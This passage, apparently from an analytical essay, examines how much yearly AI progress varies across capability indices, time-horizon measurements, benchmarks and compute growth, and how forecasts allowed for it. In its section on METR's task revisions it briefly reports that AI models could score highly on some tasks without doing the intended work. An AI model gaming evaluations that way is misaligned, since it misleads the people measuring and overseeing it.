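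The best models' scores changed little. GPT-4 is now at 126.2 and o1 at 142.7, each 0.4 points higher than before, so the gain for 2024 is still 16.5. The gain for 2025 rose from 11.7 to 12.4, mainly because the new data include GPT-5.2 Pro, which was not in the older table. OpenAI released that model on 11 December 2025, and it scores 155.1. A year's measured gain can therefore change after the year ends, because someone tests another model.

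Combining the new gains for 2024 and 2025 with the old ones for 2022 and 2023 gives an average of 11.4 points and a standard deviation that is still 4.0.

The highest score in the 2026 data is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. That is a gain of 7.4 points in the first eight months, or about 11 for a full year at the same pace. The full-year gain is not yet known. The data don't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since announced, and a single release late in the year can add a lot, as o1 did.

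A smaller revision had a larger effect on some 12-month periods. The older table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The newer table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The gain for the year ending 30 June 2024 fell from 6.5 points to 3.8, and the gain for the following year rose from 16.4 to 17.5. The calendar-year gains are unaffected because both versions came out in the same year.

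The new intervals are narrower and allow a fairer comparison between 2024 and 2025, the two best-measured calendar years. The estimated gain was 4.1 points larger in 2024. If errors are independent, the 90% intervals imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for this difference, so even the ranking of these two years is uncertain. Most of that uncertainty comes from GPT-4's wide interval, which runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

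### METR's time horizon, in doublings

METR's original measurements, known as Time Horizon 1.0, go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI reprints them with release dates. The table below shows the longest 50% time horizon at the end of each year. The gain is the number of times the horizon doubled from one value to the next, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. METR did not publish these yearly gains.

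| Year | Best measured model | Time horizon, minutes | Doublings over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 0.04 | – |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 2021 | GPT-3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (November version) | 8.56 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | o1 | 39.2 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 288.9 | 2.9 |

The six gains average 2.1 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The zero for 2021 mostly reflects sparse testing, since the data contain no model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The values for 2022 and 2023 depend on the date assigned to GPT-3.5. The table follows METR in dating it before 2023, but Epoch AI lists the version that METR tested under September 2023. With that date, 2022 would have no gain and 2023 would have 5.8 doublings.

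The last three years of time-horizon data are more useful, and they contradict the ECI. Of those years, 2023 was the slowest on the ECI but the fastest on time horizon, and 2024 was the fastest on the ECI but the slowest on time horizon. METR's tasks are mainly software work, while the ECI includes benchmarks from many subjects. Still, if year-to-year swings were large and common to all kinds of capability, both measures should show the same fast and slow years.

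The two measures agree slightly better if each year ends on 1 December. The time horizon then doubled 1.8 times in 2024 and 3.3 times in 2025, and both measures show faster progress in 2025 than in 2024. They still disagree about 2023.

Measurement error could account for much of this disagreement. A main contributor to the original study, writing for METR, says that the error bars have usually extended about a factor of two (one doubling) in each direction, and further for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. If two readings have independent errors of that size, the 95% range for the error in the gain between them is about 1.4 doublings either way. The recorded gains of the last three years differ from one another by at most 1.6 doublings. Because the models all attempt many of the same tasks, their errors are somewhat correlated, so comparisons are a bit more precise than this calculation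 implies.

METR has human completion times for few of its longest tasks and estimates the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the error would not average out, because it affects every recent model that can do such tasks but hardly affects the early ones. The contributor acknowledges that this could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

### What changed with Time Horizon 1.1

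In Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or an AI model could get a high score without doing the intended work. METR also moved its tests to different software. The new tasks changed the measured pace of progress for recent years:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
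|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is identical partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the long trend for version 1.1 still uses their old values. The shorter doubling times in the lower rows could mark a lasting change of pace, but that is a separate question from how much individual years vary.

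The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which makes any trend line through them steeper. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new version measures a slightly different quantity. The change of software had a small effect by comparison. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

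The revision moved measured progress from 2023 into 2024 and 2025. Under version 1.0, the time horizon doubled 3.8 times in 2023 and 5.1 times in the next two years together. With version 1.1's values for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 2.6 times in 2023 and 6.5 times in the next two years. The three-year total barely changed, from 8.9 doublings to 9.1, but 2023 went from an exceptionally fast year to one slower than the average of the next two.

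That comparison is flawed because the value for GPT-3.5 comes from the old version and the others from the new one. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tested whether values from the two versions can be combined in this way. Using seven models with results on both versions, Costa converted each time horizon to a base-2 logarithm and fitted a straight line to predict the new value from the old one.

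The line's slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one. A year with 2.5 doublings becomes a year with 3.0, and the standard deviation of yearly gains also grows by about a fifth. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would have been 1 and yearly gains would have stayed the same. The estimated slope roughly agrees with METR's own change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days, a 26% faster pace.

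Seven models is a small sample for this test, and the interval only just excludes 1. Dropping one model at a time gave slopes between 1.13 and 1.28, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. Costa calculates that the comparison had a 63% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as large as the one observed, and that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models. The fit also doesn't account for measurement error in the old values, which by itself would tend to make the slope too low.

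The safest way to build a yearly series is to avoid combining versions, but that leaves fewer years because version 1.1 has no estimates from before 2023. The record also has few independent checks, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit came from METR's programme and share its tasks and methods.

### The 16-hour limit

METR's method works well when a model fails many of the long tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, there is little data to show where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond most of the data.

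Even the expanded set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of them. The old version put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval extending to about 21 hours. The new version puts it at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours.

METR posted its warning about unreliable readings above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results. That limit is 1.6 doublings above the new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than the gain in each of the last three years in the table. A model released a year after Opus 4.5 could easily be beyond the limit.

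So METR's tasks cannot reliably measure the gain in 2026. An extrapolated horizon can be much too high as well as too low, so the warning does not mean that measured progress must look slow. In May 2026, METR also had no time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If METR does not test a year's best model, that year's gain will look too small and the next year's too large.

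### How a percentage score hides progress near 100%

Benchmarks with a maximum score distort yearly gains in a more predictable way. Epoch AI gives the fitted values for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Putting these into the formula for the ECI shows what a steady gain of 10 index points looks like on the benchmark:

| ECI of the model | Expected score | Change in score |
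|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1% | – |
| 135 | 10% | +9 points |
| 145 | 48% | +38 points |
| 155 | 88% | +40 points |
| 165 | 98% | +10 points |

Capability rises by the same amount in every row, but the score seems to accelerate and then stall, so the standard deviation of its gains would be large even though progress was even. Near the top of the scale, the score instead hides real differences in progress, because a very good year and a poor one produce almost the same small gain.

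The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, according to the news outlet QbitAI. In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

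Part of the later rise probably came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above about 62% on the old version. After the update, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5's score was twice GPT-5.4 Pro's, though the two models are almost level on the ECI, at 158.7 and 158.6. GPT-5.5 may be better at mathematics in particular, but the changes to the test probably explain some of the difference.

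Test conditions changed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the amount of text a model could process while working on a problem increased tenfold in November 2025. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, but technical errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts. Luck also affects scores when there are so few problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, and it solved eight at least once.

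Converting a score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), partly undoes the compression. In the formula behind the ECI, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds. From GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5, the score rose 13 percentage points and the log-odds rose 0.9. From Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose less than 10 points, but the log-odds rose 1.7, nearly twice as much as in the previous step.

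The conversion fails for scores near 100%. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. One fewer correct answer would have reduced the second gain from 1.7 to 1.0, and one more would have made it infinite. The best score on this version can rise by only one more problem in 2027, however fast mathematical ability improves.

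## Were the uneven years swings around a trend or a change of trend?

The four yearly gains on the ECI were 9.6, 7.2, 16.5 and 11.7 points, which fit two accounts of AI progress. In the first, the underlying rate stayed at about 11 points a year, and individual years varied around it with a standard deviation of 4. In the second, the trend changed around the start of 2024. Average progress rose from 8.4 points a year to 14.1, and individual years varied around those averages with a standard deviation of only about 2.7.

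The two accounts imply different mistakes by a forecaster who missed the fast years. If the rate was constant, a forecast of 11 points a year had the right centre and only needed a wide enough range. If the rate changed, a wider range around the old rate would work for a year or two and then fail, because the error grows every year. The forecaster would have needed a model in which the rate can change. The choice also affects the expected gain over the four years from the end of 2025, which is 45 points at the constant rate and 56 at the faster recent rate.

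Four gains are too few to show whether the trend changed. If they were independent draws from one normal distribution, the two halves of the record would still differ this much, relative to the scatter within each half, about 17% of the time. An analyst who searches for the best break point will find a convincing one by chance even more often. More years would help, but if yearly swings have a standard deviation of 4 points, an extra 5.7 points a year takes about two years to stand out by two standard deviations, even if the old rate is known exactly.

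Analysts therefore usually fit trends to the scores of individual models, which gives them more data points. But these points contain less information than the same number of independent scores would. Developers keep the capability they have gained, so one exceptional year raises all later scores, which can stay above the old trend line long after the pace has returned to normal.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

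Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for a change of trend. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index that Epoch AI built from results on individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks.

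Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Value at time t | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | One change of rate, if the data support it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
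| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth in the rate itself by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value at a finite date |

Reasoning models are those that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI tested the curves with hindcasts, adding one observation to the fitted data each time. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by root mean square error over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, including one that kept only models that set a record and one that filled in daily values between records so that a busy period of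 releases would not look like faster progress.

The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, time horizon and mathematics. On those measures, reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. It checked the rankings by dropping single observations or short blocks of data and seeing whether another curve then predicted best. It describes this check as approximate and not a formal test.

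The single line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent training has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

The study is good evidence against a constant rate in mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted these subjects, where software can check answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. But the study is weaker evidence of what forecasters should have predicted. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so someone forecasting the ECI that June would not have known to fit a second trend line.

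The scoring also measures only point errors, so a single line with a realistic range might have had good coverage despite its larger errors. None of the eight curves lets the growth rate drift randomly, although that is a common way to allow for changes of unknown size and date.

### How soon an acceleration can be detected

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly an analyst would notice an acceleration in AI progress. They simulated AI models whose capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen year and at a faster constant rate afterwards, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They generated benchmark scores from these, then tried to detect the acceleration from the scores alone. To do this, they fitted a line with one bend to the capability frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

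If all models sped up and noise was moderate, the test detected within two to three months that the rate had doubled. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

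The test was fast, but it often raised false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an analyst believes there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the test never misses a real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

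In the real scores, the test put the bend in April 2024. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's original scale, just short of the doubling the paper used as its threshold. The original time-horizon study had found a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four.

April 2024 is five months before the release of o1-preview, which counts against the idea that reasoning models caused the change. Epoch AI acknowledges that the split between reasoning and other models is not clean, because companies also began using more computation to answer questions and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some of these changes may have come before o1-preview. The long gap after GPT-4 and the burst of releases that followed could also produce a bend at about this date,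 even if research had advanced steadily.

But the ECI gained 12.4 points in 2025 on Epoch AI's revised scores, more than in 2022 or 2023. If the burst had only made up for the gap, progress should have slowed again that year. Two fast years in a row are better evidence of a trend break than the position of the bend, though the wide uncertainty in the early scores limits the strength of that evidence.

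### A fault that both indices may share

The trends in the ECI and METR's time horizon both steepened in 2024. This looks like independent confirmation that progress sped up, but critics object that changes in the tests could have steepened both trends.

For the ECI, the objection concerns the mix of benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most test mathematics, coding and multi-step problem solving, the skills companies were training into their reasoning models. As these benchmarks took up more of the index, it may have shifted towards measuring the new models' strengths. The newer benchmarks also separate similar models more sharply. One critic calculates that their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The ECI formula corrects for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction is reliable only if all benchmarks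 follow the same S-shaped curve.

METR fits one curve to a task set that combines very short software actions with much longer tasks. A long task requires many correct steps, so a small improvement in the reliability of each step has a large effect on the chance of completing the task. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 such steps rises from 12% to 36%. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore raise the measured time horizon slowly while models were mastering the short tasks, then quickly once they reached the long ones. The critics place this transition at about the time of the 2024 bend.

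WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so its mix of tests did not change in this way, and it shows no bend. That fits the objection and Epoch AI's explanations equally well. A better test would be a fixed set of similar tasks that was neither too easy nor too hard at any time from 2022 to 2026, but benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide one.

The objection matters most to people who want to know how capable AI models really are. Someone who forecasts a published index has to allow for any bend in its trend, including one caused by changes in how the index works.

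### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the model's scores started a second argument about whether AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic tracks its models on an internal index called AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the index uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's own benchmarks.

Anthropic fitted lines to these scores with a bend at different models. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, making it about 4.3 times as steep. At the old rate, the progress made in those two months would have taken more than eight months. With the bend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the line became only 1.9 times as steep. The larger estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, because no later model was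 available to show whether the steeper line would continue.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated the jump at about six months of progress in two months and considered several explanations. Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the ECI and might have just caught up. It might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing model size that quickly. Either explanation would make the jump a one-off. Alternatively, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, in which case the faster pace should continue. Todd thought this unlikely, estimating that AI was making overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

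The benchmark mix was another possible reason. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index gave more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depended more on mathematics. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the public index, which was on the existing trend. However, a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, which makes them weaker evidence than a separate measurement would be.

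Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the earlier AECI trend, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put it about five months ahead. The jump therefore did not immediately carry over to all of Anthropic's models. Opus 4.7 provides little evidence about the frontier, however, because Mythos Preview still had the higher score.

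The public index showed no sign of a second acceleration by the summer of 2026. Scores rose 7.4 points from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, which is close to the average of 14.5 for 2024 and 2025.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added a longer record from inside the company, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Its main result, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes, is that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it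 would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. That baseline begins around the 2024 bend, so this would be a second trend break.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. The newer, unreleased models do not fit that account. METR had scores for three of them, whose training ended between July and October, according to the Indian Express. The unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 times.

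A one-off jump could still account for part of the result. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) fitted new lines to METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but dprkay notes that compute could still have caused the jump even if it did not cause the steeper slope.

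The later trend on METR's chart is about 29 AECI points a year, compared with about 15 before. If yearly gains had the same standard deviation as on the public index, 4 points, a gain of 29 would be 3.5 standard deviations above the average, which would be hard to explain as an ordinary good year. But the 95% interval for that standard deviation extends to about 15 points, and a gain of 29 would be unremarkable if yearly gains varied that much. The comparison also assumes that one company's models scatter about as much as the whole industry's frontier.

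According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic calculated that model's score on the index from 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and that all the earlier values shifted slightly.

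Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster.

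Anthropic's statements in September were more cautious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 said the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with current trends. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of that pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

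Part of this disagreement is about causes. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, out of an overall increase to 1.9 times. The share matters for forecasts because acceleration caused by AI could lead to further acceleration, so that the rate keeps rising instead of settling at a new level.

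Some forecasters had expected a change like this, but later. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the growth of METR's measure, suggested that if the current pace continued, models in early 2028 could roughly double the speed of AI companies' internal research, and that capabilities would then grow faster. If METR's assessment is right, much of that effect arrived more than a year early. A forecast that includes a trend break can still be overconfident if it allows for only one date.

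## How much has growth in computing power varied, and did forecasts allow for it?

Chips and arithmetic operations have natural units, so a record of computing power doesn't depend on benchmarks. That should make it a cleaner test of forecasts than the capability indices. But "AI compute" can mean three different quantities, which have grown at different rates:

- **Training compute**, usually that of the largest run so far, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, according to Epoch AI.
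- **Chip sales** are the computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter or a year. They have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates.
- **Installed stock** is the computing power of all the chips that companies have bought so far and still use. It roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's stock of it for a while, because the developer can take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the stock triples. They would hold about 80% of the stock within five years. Soon afterwards, their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate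 unless chip production sped up.

### Why a stock grows smoothly and a record jumps

A stock's growth factor over a year is 1 plus that year's sales divided by the stock at the start. Suppose companies own chips worth 150 units of computing power and bought 100 of those units last year. If sales double to 200 this year, the stock grows 2.3-fold. If sales grow sixfold to 600, it grows fivefold. Sales growth differs by a factor of three between these cases, but stock growth differs by a factor of only about two, because both totals include the 150 units already owned. This smoothing is weaker for chips than for cars or houses, since chips from the latest year make up two thirds of a stock that triples annually.

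An older series from Epoch AI covers Nvidia's chips up to 2024. The growth rates below are calculated from its rounded year-end totals, so the last digits are approximate.

| Year | Growth in the amount added | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.2× | 2.1× |
| 2020 | 2.9× | 2.5× |
| 2021 | 2.4× | 2.4× |
| 2022 | 2.7× | 2.6× |
| 2023 | 1.1× | 1.7× |
| 2024 | 4.4× | 2.7× |

The standard deviation of log growth is about 0.54 for yearly additions to computing power and 0.18 for the total stock. A sales forecast that used the stock's variability would therefore give ranges about a third as wide as they should be.

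Records, by contrast, stay still for months and then jump. In Epoch AI's table of models since 2010, the record for training compute rose 36-fold in eleven days in September 2010, when a language model overtook several vision models. Today a record training run usually needs a new or enlarged data centre, and data centres also grow in steps. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, became the largest AI data centre in September 2024, with computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the record stayed there for five and a half months and then doubled in February 2025. On average it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A forecast of the year-end record could be wrong by a factor of two because a data centre opened a few weeks late.

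### The surge in chip sales in 2023

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and prices. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed. The table's growth figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026, using only companies with data for both years being compared. The 2025 figure is Epoch AI's own and uses a different method.

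| Year | Growth in the year's total sales | Growth from one fourth quarter to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4× (Nvidia only) | 5.9× |
| 2024 | 3.1× | 2.9× |
| 2025 | 2.7× | – |

Nvidia and Google chips added computing power equivalent to 1.3 million H100s in 2023 and 4.1 million in 2024. The right-hand column shows the surge in 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers. Yearly totals spread it over two years because most of the 2023 sales came late in the year. Forecasters therefore need to specify which measure they mean by "yearly growth rate".

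In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. A planner who extended the 2023 rate for one more year would have forecast about 2.4 times the actual sales. After two years, the forecast would have been almost 6 times too high. The January estimates imply a slightly smaller error for 2024, a factor of about 2.1. In either case, the planner's central estimate was wrong because it treated an exceptional year's growth as normal.

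Fitting one line through all the quarters would have reduced this error but not removed it. Epoch AI did that in January 2026 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The later estimate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 is below that interval, which allowed for uncertainty about the slope of a single line but not for a surge followed by slower growth.

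The slowdown after 2023 is too large to be ordinary estimation error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for H100 sales in late 2023 extend just under a fifth above and below its estimates. Independent errors of that size in each quarter would usually change the ratio of one year's growth to the next year's by a factor of no more than 1.5, but the observed factor was 2.1 to 2.4.

A change in method can matter more. In the older Nvidia series, the stock of computing power grew more slowly in 2023 than in any of the other five years, and the amount added was only a tenth more than in 2022. In the newer series, Nvidia's sales roughly quadrupled in 2023. The two series may date sales differently, but shifting the older one by three months still leaves 2023 with the slowest growth in the stock. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI revenue rose more than fourfold in 2023, which supports the newer figures. A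 forecaster who had used the older series would have misjudged which year was unusual, and the published intervals would not have revealed the error.

Growth in computing power sold is growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Between 2024 and 2025, spending growth slowed while growth in performance per dollar sped up. Epoch AI found that a dollar bought 23% more performance in 2024 than in 2023, then 91% more in 2025, as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Its quarterly figures imply that spending rose 3.1-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025, though 2024 spending is slightly inflated because the data cover more companies from that year. Total computing power sold therefore grew 3.8-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025, varying less than either part. Two years are too few to establish a pattern, but if this offset is typical, a model that samples spending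 and performance independently will overstate how much total growth varies.

More spurts are likely. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. The computing power of the chips that Broadcom supplies for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The quarterly data may understate such jumps, because Epoch AI assumes constant sales within each reporting period when it converts companies' accounts to calendar quarters.

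### Estimates of training-compute growth since 2018

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Later estimates were much lower. Epoch AI's 2022 study of notable models found about fourfold growth a year from 2010 to 2022, and in its 2024 update Epoch AI recommended a range of four- to fivefold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is fivefold a year.

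The differences between these studies show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of trend. If compute grew fourfold a year after 2018, a forecast that extended OpenAI's trend would have been too high by a factor of 2.9 after one year and almost 70 after four. An error of that size comes from using the wrong average rate, and no sensible allowance for good and bad years would cover it. Because the studies cover different periods and different sets of models, the differences do not show that growth slowed after 2018 and then recovered.

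Epoch AI's current 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, four- to sixfold a year, again covers only uncertainty about the trend, so it leaves out the effect of a large training run that arrives a few months early or late.

Growth in training compute may also slow soon, because part of it has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not economical, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If compute is growing fivefold a year, losing the contribution from longer runs would reduce that to about 3.6-fold, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once. Because this possible slowdown has a known cause and an approximate date, forecasters can include it directly instead of just widening the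 range.

### Missing figures for the most important models

Testing these forecasts requires knowing how much compute the largest training runs used, and developers increasingly keep that secret. Costa's audit of 62 selected AI systems, which ended in August 2026, found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers do not release the model's weights), including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because they depend on the developer and the date.

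Missing compute figures, like the models that METR has not tested, can make steady growth look uneven. Suppose the true record grows fivefold every year, from 1 to 5, 25 and 125, but the developer of the third model doesn't disclose its compute. The known record is then 1, 5, 5 and 125, so growth seems to stop for a year and then reach 25-fold. If the fourth developer doesn't disclose its compute either, growth seems to have ended. The largest run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A yearly series based on known runs would therefore show no growth after that date until someone estimated a larger one.

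The known record is a lower limit on the true record, so it can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. Coverage calculated only from models with known compute would also be misleading, because it would leave out many of the models that forecasters were trying to predict. Chip sales avoid this problem but do not show how developers divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

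### The Metaculus questions

In 2019, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. An analyst calculated what amounts to a PIT value for each of these, using the site's combined forecast when the question closed. The forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on compute. Because these errors offset each other, the pooled values were still consistent with calibrated forecasts.

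The compute questions covered measures such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips (GPUs) and the total speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, not training runs. According to Open Philanthropy's analysis, most of those supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines have no GPUs. The result is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters overestimate the growth of AI training.

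The compute forecasts missed because they were biased, but there are also signs that forecast ranges were too narrow. Across all categories, when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the ranges had been right, only one in five of those outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile.

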